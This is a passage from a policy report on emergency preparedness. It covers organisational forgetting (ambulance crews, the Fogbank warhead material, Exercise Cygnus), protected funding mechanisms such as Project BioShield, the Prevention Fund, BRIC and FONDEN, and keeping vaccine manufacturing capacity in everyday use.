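Ambulance crews are a closer match for emergency preparedness than shipyards, and their records show who did the work. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, studied about 140,000 ambulance calls for injured patients in Mississippi between 2001 and 2005. They measured performance by the time taken to get a patient to hospital, adjusted for the injury, the place, the time of day and other differences between calls.

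The companies carried about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, which compounds to about 24% after a year. Because the records followed individual paramedics, David and Brachet could separate the effect of turnover from that of fading skills. Past experience kept 77% of its value each quarter if the paramedic was still at the company, but only 37% if the paramedic had left. Over a year, those rates compound to about 35% and 2%. Turnover accounted for about 62% of the forgetting, and fading skills for the rest.

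The effect on patients was smaller than these percentages suggest. Paramedics with 50% more experience finished about 40 seconds faster on calls that averaged 36 minutes. Losing experience probably does more harm in work that people do rarely, because they don't get new practice every week as ambulance crews do.

The rate of forgetting also depends on the kind of work. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no loss over seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, reports that after a break people may forget much of a step-by-step procedure but hardly lose skills of continuous control, such as steering. A lot of emergency work is procedural, such as putting on protective clothing in the right order or activating a crisis unit.

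### Fogbank

The United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, needed it to refurbish the W76, a submarine missile warhead. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an official audit, found that the agency had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had since retired or left, and the agency had dismantled the production plant, apart from a small pilot plant.

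The agency knew this was a problem. In 2000 it listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and made a sensible plan with three parts:

- **A new factory, two years early.** Staff would have time to relearn the process before full production. But the construction schedule had no slack, and the agency and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. The factory was the first new one at the site in 30 years, and it opened about a year late.
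- **Practice in the pilot plant.** Work there stopped after 2003 because the agency had moved the money to more urgent programmes. It resumed in 2004, and staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected quality, but they did less of this work than planned.
- **A substitute material.** The agency dropped this idea early on, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. The Navy also preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests.

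In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. This cost $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

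In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied losing the recipe for Fogbank, though it admitted that retirements had made the material harder to remake. It also said it had solved the problems and that the new material was at least as good as the old. But according to an official Los Alamos journal quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, most of the original staff were no longer available, and their successors had reconstructed the process from historical records.

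Those records left out something the original makers never knew. According to the Los Alamos journal, the process depended on an impurity in the old raw material, and modern cleaning removed the impurity. Better record-keeping in the 1980s might therefore not have preserved this knowledge.

The loss of staff and records created the risk, and poor management then used up the time for dealing with it. A commentator at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was therefore only partly right to argue that the audit showed bad management, not a lack of expertise. GAO points out that the factory's one-year delay was almost exactly as long as the programme's.

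After similar trouble with another warhead, the W87, the agency had warned in its own review that "we did it before so we can do it again" was often a false assumption, but it then made the same assumption about Fogbank.

### Lessons that stayed on paper

Britain's preparations for a pandemic show the same gap between recording a lesson and acting on it. In October 2016, about 950 officials and emergency planners took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans and capacity could not cope with such a pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons, including the need to work out how social care could take on more people.

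By June 2020, officials had fully acted on only eight of the 22 lessons, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. One reason was that the government had moved staff to planning for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. The report was less than four years old and many of the people who had taken part were still in government, so the lessons hadn't been forgotten in the ordinary sense. Those people knew what to do but were busy with other work. Eight out of 22 is only a rough measure of how much remained undone, because a small change to a document counts the same as rebuilding social care.

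In 2016, Obama's National Security Council staff finished a 69-page pandemic playbook. It listed questions for officials to ask at each stage of an outbreak, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment and, if not, whether to release some from the national stockpile. When Politico published the playbook in March 2020, the Trump administration said it was dated and that newer biodefence plans had superseded it.

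That reply may have been reasonable, since newer plans can be better. But the pattern has recurred. STAT reported in May 2026 that plans left by the Biden administration had been set aside during an Ebola outbreak. In both cases the plans survived the change of president, but the successors had no reason to trust them and no colleagues who had helped write them and could explain why each step was there.

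### What helps organisations remember

Regular exercises should slow the loss of skills, but many governments hold large ones too rarely for that. If unused skills kept 77% of their value each quarter, as in the ambulance companies, a drill every three months would refresh them after a loss of 23%. After three years without practice, only about 4% would remain. A national exercise every few years is therefore better for finding faults in a plan than for keeping people in practice. Short drills, or using the same skills in daily work, can keep people in practice more cheaply. Finding faults is only useful if someone fixes them, and each lesson from Cygnus could have had a named official, a deadline and a published record of progress.

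Career staff protect against turnover, which was the larger source of forgetting in Mississippi. The aircraft strikes suggest that a fairly small group of experienced supervisors can preserve much of what an organisation has learned, as long as they keep working. Preserving capability costs money, and a large part of Fogbank's extra cost went on keeping an assembly plant on standby for a year. David and Brachet also note that retaining staff can conflict with keeping their skills fresh. Flexible schedules may persuade paramedics to stay, while strict schedules can prevent the long gaps between shifts in which skills fade.

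A reserve of former responders is cheaper. Bernard's return in 2002 and the epidemiologist Rachel Idowu's in 2026 were informal versions of this. In the ambulance data, a departed paramedic's experience was of almost no benefit to the company after a year, but the paramedic still had the skill. A government that can call such people back might recover some of it. The main limits are that former responders grow older, their contacts go out of date, and many will already be working in hospitals that need them during an epidemic.

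Written records can stay useful for decades. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989 and documented its work thoroughly. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says the records were nearly forgotten in a vault after the plant shut down, but now help the laboratory make better-informed decisions about its own production. The laboratory has an interest in celebrating its archives, but the contrast with Fogbank is still a good argument for keeping detailed records and making sure people can find them.

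Documents can't replace practice, however. kingcnut retells Hidalgo's story of Moses Brown, an American textile manufacturer who owned a copy of an English spinning machine but couldn't run it properly. Samuel Slater, who had worked with the original machines in England, had to come and repair it. An organisation may have similar trouble with a playbook if nobody there has used it.

### When the memory is wrong

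Organisations can also remember things that they would do better to forget. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* points out that forgetting can be deliberate and useful. The Fogbank audit describes how an outdated requirement affected the refurbishment of another weapon, the B61 bomb. NNSA tested the bomb under conditions that the military had specified in the 1960s and no longer used. Changing the requirement took four years, and in the meantime the agency spent time and money on a substitute material that it didn't need.

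Britain's pandemic plans had a similar fault. The national strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It assumed that trying to stop a new pandemic virus from spreading would fail and waste resources. That was a defensible view of influenza, but it left the country with little planning for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine, and the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Even if officials had acted on all 22 lessons from Cygnus, the country would have been better prepared mainly for another influenza pandemic. French planning had the same weakness.

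Earlier in 2016, the government had also rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, in Exercise Alice, which raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. The exercise had far less influence on national planning than influenza did. Better memory alone would not have corrected this, because officials remembered the influenza plan best. Planners could reduce the risk by writing down which diseases each assumption fits and what evidence should make them abandon it. They could also change the disease from one exercise to the next, so that they discover in a rehearsal, before a real outbreak, whether a plan works only for influenza.

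## Protecting preparedness money from yearly budget politics

Drills and experienced staff cost money every year, even when legislators aren't thinking about disasters. Protected funding comes from a levy, a fund, a fixed share or a multi-year law, so it doesn't depend on a yearly vote. Finland, Switzerland and the Netherlands use levies. The United States has tried several other methods since 2004, and Mexico ran a national disaster fund for more than two decades.

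### Ten years of money at once: Project BioShield

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government wanted drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. Companies had little reason to develop them because hardly anyone needs them in ordinary times, so the government promised to buy them through Project BioShield. But a company planning years of development has reason to doubt a promise that Congress must renew every year. In 2003 Congress therefore made an advance appropriation, which provided $5.593 billion for fiscal years 2004 to 2013 in a single law.

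Congress made up to $3.418 billion of the BioShield money available in the first five years, and the rest, along with anything left over, in the next five, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). The health secretary needed the president's approval to draw on the money, and President Bush gave his budget office the power to grant that approval in 2004, according to the health department's *Project BioShield Funding*. The Department of Homeland Security first had to determine that the agent in question posed a material threat to the population.

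By the end of the ten years, the department had committed $3.309 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. About $1.45 billion went to anthrax vaccine and treatments, $1.1 billion to smallpox, $476 million to a botulism antitoxin, and the rest to protection against radiation and nerve agents. The first contract was with a company called VaxGen, which was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $879 million. The department cancelled it in 2006 after VaxGen missed a milestone. Because payment depended on delivery, VaxGen kept only about $2 million.

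Congress took back the other $2.291 billion, or 41% of the reserve. This sounds like a raid, but nearly all of the money stayed in related work:

| Where the money went | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Developing drugs and vaccines that were not yet ready to buy | $1,825 million |
| Basic research on biodefence and emerging diseases | $304 million |
| Pandemic influenza | $137 million |
| Cancelled outright | $25 million |

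However, the transfers used the reserve to pay for some work that yearly budgets might otherwise have covered. They spared Congress from finding new money for development, which it did not fund directly until fiscal 2014.

When the ten years ended, Congress returned to yearly votes and provided $255 million for purchases in fiscal 2014. That was 23% less than the department had committed in an average year, and less than half of the roughly $560 million a year in the original plan. Developers argued that long-term funding had made it easier to win support from their own managers and outside investors, but the Congressional Research Service pointed out that NASA and the Defense Department manage complicated multiyear purchases with annual funding. Congress also let the 2014 money remain available until spent, so the department could save it for a year when several products were ready.

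BioShield's later funding supports the sceptics of advance funding. Congress voted $850 million for the programme in fiscal 2026, far more than the earlier average of $330 million, even after adjusting for inflation. Yearly votes evidently didn't leave it short of money in the long run, though nobody can count the companies that may have stayed away when funding was low.

### A permanent appropriation: the Prevention Fund

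Under mandatory spending, a permanent law provides the money every year until Congress passes another law to change it, so the money continues even if Congress is deadlocked. Public health groups had wanted funding like this for years, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 established the Prevention and Public Health Fund to provide it. The fund was to start at $500 million and rise to $2 billion a year from fiscal 2015.

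The fund has no emergency trigger. It supports prevention in general, including vaccination and anti-smoking campaigns, with a smaller amount for work such as epidemiology and laboratories. It therefore tests the funding method more than it tests preparedness.

Congress amended the fund's schedule five times between 2012 and 2022. Budget forecasts include planned mandatory spending, so cutting it counts as a saving. The sponsors of a bill that would cost $1 billion can cut $1 billion from the fund's future payments and say the bill pays for itself. Most of the amendments were in the sections of laws that listed such savings.

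Legislators usually cut the fund for the next few years and promised to restore the money later. Under the original law, the fund would have reached $2 billion in fiscal 2015. The 2012 amendment delayed that to 2022, a 2016 amendment delayed it to 2025, and current law delays it until after fiscal 2029. From fiscal 2010 to 2023 the fund paid out about $12.3 billion, or 53% of the $23 billion originally planned, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024). Amendments account for about $10 billion of the shortfall, and automatic budget cuts for another $671 million.

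The executive diverted money too. Through 2013 the health secretary decided how to divide the fund, and that year spent $454 million, almost half the fund, on enrolling people in the new health insurance. The department argued that insured people get more preventive care. That is true, but the same argument would justify spending a prevention fund on almost any part of medicine. The CDC's share fell from $809 million to $463 million in a year. Both supporters and opponents of the fund objected, and since fiscal 2014 Congress has divided the money itself in its yearly spending laws.

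Protected money can also replace ordinary money instead of adding to it. After inflation, the CDC's core budget never exceeded its 2010 level from 2011 to 2023. It might have fallen further without the fund, so this doesn't prove that the fund achieved nothing. But the latest budget suggests some replacement. In fiscal 2026 the CDC's money from the fund rose by $212 million while its ordinary appropriation fell by $232 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026).

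President Trump's request for fiscal 2027 would abolish the fund, which now supplies $1.398 billion of the CDC's budget.

### Reserves that wait for an emergency

While Congress argued over Zika money in 2016, the CDC diverted money from its own preparedness grants to the response. Two years later, Congress created the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund. The CDC's director can use it as soon as the health secretary either declares a public health emergency or determines that one could be imminent and could threaten national security or Americans' health. The CDC has used it for Ebola, mpox and COVID-19.

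Only money already in the fund is protected, because new deposits still depend on Congress. Congress has deposited $275 million through regular yearly votes, in amounts from $10 million to $85 million, and $600 million through two emergency laws in 2020. In March 2026 the fund had $541.3 million left. This would cover the $394 million that Congress gave the CDC for Zika, but less than a third of the $1.771 billion it gave the agency for Ebola in 2014. If a crisis emptied the fund, Congress would need more than 20 years to restore that balance at the recent rate of $25 million a year.

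A reserve can run down without being repealed if Congress stops adding money to it. The Public Health Emergency Fund, an older reserve, still exists in law, but Congress has put nothing into it for many years. Its balance is $56,508, which is not enough to employ an epidemiologist for a year.

Even a full reserve does little for preparedness in a quiet period. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues) defines a trigger as the official act, such as declaring an emergency, that separates preparedness from response. Money held until a trigger can speed up the response, but it can't pay to train nurses five years earlier. The American fund's "imminent" test allows spending earlier, probably by weeks.

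### A share of disaster spending: BRIC

A 2018 law tied preparedness money to disaster relief, much as the 1988 law had tied it to federal repair aid. To reduce future damage, the president could set aside up to 6% of estimated federal spending on certain disaster grants. If those grants came to $10 billion, up to $600 million could go to flood walls and similar projects. The money would grow after bad years without a separate vote. FEMA, which manages the relief fund, used the set-aside to start the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) programme in fiscal 2020. Congress later added $1 billion over five years. States, territories and tribes apply, often on behalf of towns, and FEMA picks the projects.

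Applicants requested more than three times the money on offer in the first four rounds, but FEMA spent it slowly. FEMA had selected projects worth $4.6 billion, but by late March 2026 it had legally committed only about $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026) reports that a GAO audit found FEMA had reimbursed just $62 million and closed out 37 projects by March 2025. FEMA typically took seven to nine months to review an application and award the money.

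On 4 April 2025 FEMA announced in a press release that it was ending BRIC. Its acting head, Cameron Hamilton, called the programme "wasteful and ineffective", according to FedAgent's *FEMA Restarts BRIC Disaster Grant Program after Federal Court Order*. The slow spending gave his complaint some support, but the claim that such projects don't work is weaker. Bloomberg Government's *FEMA’s Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* reports that the states' lawsuit cited research putting the savings at about $6 per dollar. But that figure appears to be based on two decades of federal projects, most of which predate BRIC, and 37 closed projects are too few to judge BRIC itself.

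The case then went as follows:

- **May 2025:** FEMA told a House committee that it had made BRIC's money available for the general relief fund.
- **July:** Twenty states sued. FEMA's new acting head told the court that the agency had not ended the programme, and the Justice Department said that nobody had repurposed the money.
- **August:** Judge Richard Stearns barred the government from spending BRIC's money on anything else while the case continued.
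- **December:** Stearns ruled that FEMA had ended the programme unlawfully and ordered it to reverse the decision.
- **February 2026:** The states returned to court because FEMA had not complied.
- **6 March:** Stearns gave FEMA 21 days to invite new applications. FEMA did so on 25 March, offering $1 billion for two fiscal years together.

Applications closed on 23 July 2026, and FEMA (2026) capped each applicant at 15% of the money. If reviews take as long as they used to, the first awards would come between late February and late April 2027, about two years after the cancellation.

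The states won, but the ruling doesn't require FEMA to approve any particular project, and FEMA may still replace BRIC with another programme. The agency's monthly reports up to early April 2026 showed no new money set aside for BRIC since March 2025. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) reports that communities had to scale back projects they had planned for years. Maryland alone had more than $80 million at stake, including money for flood protection in the town of Crisfield and in South Baltimore.

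### A national disaster fund: Mexico's FONDEN

Mexico created its natural disaster fund, FONDEN, in 1996. Budget law later required the government to reserve at least 0.4% of the federal budget for FONDEN and two smaller funds, one of which paid for prevention. FONDEN itself mainly paid to rebuild roads, schools, hospitals and the homes of poor families, so it protected money for what this report calls relief. When a state asked for help after a disaster, a technical agency checked whether the event met a fixed standard. For heavy rain, the standard was a threshold based on past rainfall.

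That threshold also allowed a good test of the fund. *Insuring Growth* (2016), by Alain de Janvry, Alejandro del Valle and Elisabeth Sadoulet, compared municipalities where rainfall was just above the threshold with others where it was just below. The two groups had suffered similar storms, but only the first qualified for money. The paper used night-time light in satellite images to measure economic activity, and found that access to FONDEN raised local activity by 2% to 4% in the following year. This is strong evidence that quick, rule-based rebuilding helps, but it doesn't show that the fund reduced damage in later storms.

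In October 2020 Mexico's Congress voted to dissolve more than 100 public trust funds, including FONDEN's. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, whose party led the majority, said the trusts were opaque and invited corruption. The government still pays for disasters, but through the ordinary budget and with more discretion over who gets help.

### Congress and presidents threaten the money in different ways

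| Instrument | How long it has lasted | Who weakened or ended it | How |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioShield reserve | 10 years, as planned | Congress | Cancellations and transfers in seven spending laws |
| Prevention Fund | 16 years so far | Congress, and the health secretary in 2013 | Five amendments and automatic cuts; a diversion within the secretary's powers |
| Rapid response reserve | 8 years so far | Nobody yet | Small deposits are its main weakness |
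| Public Health Emergency Fund | Still in law, nearly empty | Congress | No deposits |
| BRIC | Under 5 years before its cancellation; now reopened | The executive | A press release, which a court overruled |
| FONDEN | About 24 years | The president and his majority in Congress | One law dissolving many trusts |

A legislature usually has to pass a law to take protected money away, and members who want to do so may lose the vote or decide that the fight isn't worth the trouble. This protects permanent appropriations and probably helps explain why the Prevention Fund has survived repeated attempts at repeal.

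An executive can stop money by failing to act. After a law passes, officials must invite applications, choose projects, sign agreements and pay bills before a flood wall is finished, and any of these steps can stall. Congress never voted to end BRIC, yet FEMA awarded no BRIC grants from April 2025 until March 2026. A permanent law is little help against this kind of delay. In this case, it helped that the law imposed duties clear enough for a judge to enforce and that the states had lost enough to sue. Even then, the states needed about five months to win their lawsuit and more than three months longer to get applications reopened.

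BRIC was especially exposed because FEMA chose each project. Paying every state automatically by formula would give officials fewer chances to stop the money, but it would also fund weaker projects.

Grawert and Abazajian (2026), in *Administration’s Arbitrary, Unlawful Cuts to FEMA Funding and Staff Threaten American Communities*, argue that FEMA's cancelled grants and staff cuts go far beyond the president's authority. The health department has also cancelled grants. By 13 May 2026, it had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion unspent, the Congressional Research Service found. Congress has responded with a fiscal 2026 law that makes the detailed amounts for CDC programmes legally binding. Previously, they were only instructions in an accompanying document. The law also requires the department to keep enough staff for its legal duties and to notify Congress at least three days before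 ending a grant. A court could potentially enforce the binding amounts, but three days' notice does little more than let members of Congress object sooner.

The staffing rule may matter most, because a fund with no one to run it can stall even after the administration has stopped resisting. Stearns accepted that layoffs and a budget freeze had contributed to FEMA's delay in obeying his order, according to Smart Cities Dive.

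### The case against protection

Protecting preparedness money from yearly budget politics reduces democratic control over it. A yearly vote lets newly elected legislators change priorities, while a permanent fund keeps paying for what an earlier majority wanted. In its first years, the Prevention Fund let one official set priorities, and critics in Congress fairly objected. Having Congress divide the money each year restored some control but also brought back yearly budget politics.

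Protected money can also stay tied to an old threat. BioShield's reserve was for deliberate attacks, and its list of qualifying agents included anthrax, plague and Ebola but no influenza or coronavirus. In March 2009, Congress moved $137 million from the reserve to pandemic influenza. Laboratories confirmed the first H1N1 cases the following month. Taking the money out of the reserve probably left the country better prepared for the H1N1 pandemic, although the sum was only about 2% of the reserve.

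Unspent balances tempt people who need money for other purposes. The large transfers out of BioShield began in its sixth year, when much of the money was still unspent because the products weren't ready. In 2023 Congress cancelled unspent COVID-19 money, including an estimated $1.5 billion at the CDC. Unlike an emergency reserve, a programme such as BRIC doesn't have to keep a balance, but its slow reviews left billions of dollars uncommitted for FEMA to reclaim.

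Shorter commitments would answer some of these objections. The Congressional Research Service suggested funding BioShield for more than one year but less than four, because the longer the money remains unspent, the more chances later Congresses have to take it. Companies would have some certainty, and the choice of threats would come up for review again within a single presidential term, but an administration could still refuse to spend the money.

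## Keeping emergency capacity in everyday use

Protected money can maintain a vaccine factory, but the staff will lose their skills if they have nothing to make. Using emergency capacity for ordinary work between crises addresses that problem and can also reduce the amount of money that needs protecting.

Cold capacity is equipment that its owner has shut down and stored, like a mothballed factory or a mobile hospital in a warehouse. Warm capacity stays in ordinary use at a low level so that it can expand quickly. A US Senate bill listed by Bill Sponsor has a section on "warm base manufacturing capacity", and the European Commission has asked drug companies for "ever-warm" capacity, according to Citeline's *EU Wants Pharma To Offer ‘Ever-Warm’ Vaccine & Drug Production Capacity*. Dual use goes further by giving people or equipment a full peacetime job as well as an emergency role, as when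 a fire crew also answers medical calls.

### What everyday use preserves

People lose skills more slowly when they use them regularly, as ambulance crews do. In a vaccine factory, regular work also gives managers a reason to hire experienced people and time to test the equipment. A factory that supplies the public has to show, over many batches, that quality stays high at large volumes.

Everyday use also reveals faults. Officials at BARDA, the US agency that develops emergency drugs and vaccines, told GAO that they found it hard to assess a factory when it wasn't making a product. In those cases, they mostly checked whether the operator was complying with its contract.

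A factory with customers has people who will fight to keep it open, while the White House pandemic office had no comparable defenders. Becker (2026) reports in *With flu season in full swing, vaccine makers GSK, CSL Sequiris* that American flu vaccination is at historically low levels and that three large manufacturers are running campaigns to raise it. The manufacturers want sales, not pandemic preparedness, but the sales help keep the factories running.

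### The cost test

Warm capacity is worth its yearly cost, C, if

C < p × m × L

Here p is the chance of the crisis in a given year, m is the number of months the capacity would save, and L is the loss from each month of delay. With a 2% chance, six months saved and a loss of $100 billion a month, the limit is 0.02 × 6 × $100 billion, or $12 billion a year. The 2% roughly matches the earlier estimate for another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, while the other two numbers are illustrative.

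On these numbers, each month saved is worth $2 billion a year. Suppose a cold factory would cost $0.5 billion a year and save two months, while a warm one would cost $3 billion a year and save six. Both are worth more than they cost, but the warm one is the better choice because the extra $2.5 billion buys four more months, worth $8 billion. If the warm factory saved only one month more than the cold one, that month would be worth $2 billion, and the extra money would not be worth spending.

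The $12 billion limit applies to the combined spending on everything needed to save the six months, not to each factory. Only months that the country would otherwise lose count, so a second factory may add little if the first can meet most of the demand. The formula also assumes that the capacity works. If it has only a 30% chance of working, the limit falls to $3.6 billion.

Dual use makes the test easier to pass, because the ordinary output covers part or all of the cost. England's flu vaccination programme prevented an estimated 104,000 hospital admissions and 7,100 deaths in the winter of 2025–26, according to *CSL Seqirus announces strengthened vaccine partnership with UK government* (Everson, 2026). A government could easily justify such a programme even if there were no risk of a pandemic.

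### Seasonal flu vaccine

The factories that make flu vaccine every year would also make most of the vaccine in an influenza pandemic. Taaffe, Goldin and colleagues, in *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2023*, estimated for WHO that manufacturers could produce 1.53 billion seasonal doses a year, or between 4.13 and 8.26 billion pandemic doses.

The pandemic figures are higher because a seasonal dose protects against three or four strains of influenza, while a pandemic dose needs to protect against only one. A factory that can make 10 million three-strain doses could make about 30 million single-strain doses with the same amount of antigen, the ingredient the immune system learns to recognise. Some manufacturers also have adjuvants, additives that strengthen the immune response. If an adjuvant halved the antigen needed, the factory could make 60 million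 doses. The lower global estimate assumes twice as much antigen per pandemic dose as the higher one.

Earlier WHO surveys, including *The 2015 global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccine* and *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2019*, show how capacity has grown.

| Year | Seasonal doses a year | Pandemic doses a year (best case from 2015 on) |
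| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 2015 | 1.47 billion | 6.37 billion |
| 2019 | 1.48 billion | 8.31 billion |
| 2023 | 1.53 billion | 8.26 billion |

Seasonal capacity roughly tripled by 2015, and pandemic capacity grew with it. But seasonal demand can't explain all of the growth in pandemic capacity, which rose by almost 2 billion doses between 2015 and 2019 while seasonal capacity hardly changed. *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines*, a 2020 review, attributes part of the growth since 2009 to wider use of adjuvants and the move from three-strain to four-strain vaccines.

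The best case is very optimistic because it assumes that factories could switch to the pandemic vaccine immediately, although 13 manufacturers make seasonal vaccine for both hemispheres and have little time between production runs. The first doses would take four to six months. Most people would probably need two doses, so a full year's output would cover only about half the world. The data are also incomplete, since only 18 of the 32 manufacturers gave Taaffe and colleagues new capacity figures and most of the other figures came from the 2019 survey.

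Falling demand now threatens this capacity. Manufacturers distributed 679 million doses in 2023, a drop of 17%, according to the industry body IFPMA. In October 2025 the vaccine maker CSL said it expected American flu vaccination to fall by 12% that season, and by 14% among people aged 65 and over. It postponed plans to turn its flu vaccine business, CSL Seqirus, into a separate company, as Fierce Pharma's *CSL delays flu vaccine unit spinoff as US immunization rates plummet* reports.

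Global capacity had not fallen by 2023, so it does not follow demand closely in the short run, though it probably does so more closely over longer periods. The 2015 survey found that capacity had dropped in Europe and the Americas, and suggested weaker seasonal demand as the reason.

Governments can support these factories with advance contracts for pandemic vaccine. In September 2026 the UK extended its advance-purchase agreement with CSL Seqirus until 2031. If WHO declares an influenza pandemic, the UK can buy more than 100 million doses from the company's Liverpool factory. In March 2026 Canada signed a contract for vaccine from a new Australian factory (CSL, 2026). Emergency orders can also support the ordinary business. CSL Seqirus's sales rose by 2% in its 2025 financial year because orders to prepare for avian flu made up for lower American vaccination, according to pharmaphorum's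 *Falling flu vaccine sales in US stall CSL's Seqirus spinout*.

### The American vaccine centres

The United States tried to keep emergency vaccine capacity in regular use, but it was used much less than intended. Vaccine had arrived too late for most of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, so in 2012 the health department set up three manufacturing centres. Emergent BioSolutions ran one in Baltimore, Texas A&M University ran another, and the third, in North Carolina, later passed to CSL Seqirus. The contracts called for at least 50 million doses within four months of an influenza pandemic. Between emergencies, the centres were meant to help other companies develop and make emergency drugs and vaccines.

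The government spent about $400 million on factories, equipment and training for the centres, but before COVID-19 it placed only six orders with them, mainly for small batches and worth $33 million in total. An internal review in 2018 found that two centres were using none of their capacity and the third was using 7%.

Other companies could have provided the work, but many stayed away. They feared that the government would push them out when it needed the space and that inexperienced staff would delay their products.

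GAO found that BARDA spent about $4 million a year on orders across the programme, while officials estimated that keeping a single facility ready cost $30 million to $60 million. BARDA avoided certifying centres as ready because it would then have owed them fees it couldn't pay. BARDA asked for money for upkeep, but the department's budgets for fiscal 2018 to 2020 didn't include any.

Under the cost test's illustrative figures, $60 million a year would be worth spending if it brought mass vaccination forward by about a day. Saving that money therefore looks foolish, although this assumes the country's vaccine supply would depend on that factory.

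When COVID-19 arrived, the government paid more than $750 million to reserve space at the two centres still in the programme. Emergent's contract, signed in May 2020, was worth $628 million. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had inspected the Baltimore factory in April and found that employees weren't trained for their particular tasks. In June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the factory ready for commercial production. Emergent then hired many temporary workers, most with little or no pharmaceutical experience, according to *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a congressional staff report from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

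In March 2021 Emergent discovered that it had cross-contaminated vaccine made for Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. Production stopped from April to July, and the government ended the contract in November, after paying $330 million. The subcommittee later announced in *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) that more than 525 million doses had been wasted. The FDA did release more than 180 million doses that the factory had made before the shutdown.

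BARDA officials blamed the years without regular work. They said a factory in steady use would already have had tested quality systems, while these centres had to build them during the pandemic. The small batches that Emergent had made earlier had prepared it poorly for mass production. Texas A&M's main subcontractor also had problems, such as inconsistent record-keeping, which supports this explanation because it suggests that the trouble wasn't limited to one company.

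But BARDA had reason to prefer a lack of money as the explanation, and Emergent's management clearly made matters worse. An executive said he had warned senior colleagues about poor quality systems "for a few years". Before an FDA visit in February 2021, employees removed tags that marked batches with possible quality problems. Another 135 million doses, made after production resumed, had to be thrown away, although by then the factory had been busy for a year. Regular work seems necessary for readiness, but it can't make up for bad management.

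The department planned to replace the centres with a partnership that included larger manufacturers, whose commercial work would keep their staff in practice. When GAO reported in February 2023, the partnership had no dedicated funding.

### Reserving capacity in Europe

The European Union pays for access to factories that companies already run. In June 2023 it signed a contract with four suppliers, who agreed to keep capacity operational for three types of vaccine and to provide up to 325 million doses a year in an emergency. HaDEA (2023), the EU's health and digital agency, calls this network of suppliers EU FAB. The European Commission gets priority once it activates the network. The suppliers must also keep their facilities up to date and monitor their supply chains, according to Zawya's *EU secures vaccine deals with Pfizer and others for future pandemic*.

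The European Commission (2022) planned to spend €160 million a year on this, or about 49 cents for each dose of yearly capacity. If the network were needed once in 50 years, the fees would total €8 billion by then, or about €25 for each dose produced in the first year, not including the price of the vaccine itself. By the cost test, this would be worthwhile if it saved two or three days (treating a euro as a dollar).

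EU FAB should avoid the main American mistake because its suppliers also make other products. But it hasn't yet been tested in a pandemic, and a supplier could collect the fee while letting its reserved production line fall out of readiness. The Commission could guard against this by occasionally ordering a full-scale batch at short notice.

In 2018 the British government pledged £66 million for the Vaccine Manufacturing and Innovation Centre in Oxfordshire. Duckett, in *UK’s state-backed vaccine manufacturing centre sold*, describes a plan for the centre to develop new vaccines and make small quantities for rare diseases such as Ebola and Lassa fever, then provide extra capacity in a pandemic. It wasn't open when COVID-19 arrived. The government added £131 million to expand it and speed it up, but the project ran late and over budget, and in April 2022 the American manufacturer Catalent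 bought the unfinished building.

Officials defended the sale in the Office for Life Sciences' *Vaccine Onshoring Programme Monitoring Report 2022/23* (2025), saying that Britain no longer needed the centre as planned and that a commercial owner would make it part of the country's vaccine industry. The second argument is reasonable, because a private factory with customers stays readier to produce than a public one without them. But Catalent later delayed the project, and The Press and Journal reported that Ian McCubbin, a former adviser to the government's vaccine taskforce, told MPs the "mothballing" was a mistake. A private owner will keep a factory in use only while it has a commercial reason to, unless the government pays it to continue.

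The centre never opened, so its failure is weak evidence about whether dual use works. But it shows that a government can lose interest in emergency capacity before finishing it, even during a pandemic.

### A head start from rabies

Routine vaccine research helped Britain make a COVID-19 vaccine. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers worked on a way to mass-produce a similar vaccine against rabies. In 2019 they used part of the new process, on a smaller scale, to make doses for clinical trials. From January 2020 they built their large-scale manufacturing of the COVID-19 vaccine on that work, as one of them told a UK parliamentary committee.

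The witness called this "a little bit lucky", which is fair, since the rabies project happened to be recent and to use a similar vaccine. A government can't plan for such a coincidence, but it can make one more likely by funding ordinary work on several types of vaccine.

### Where everyday use falls short

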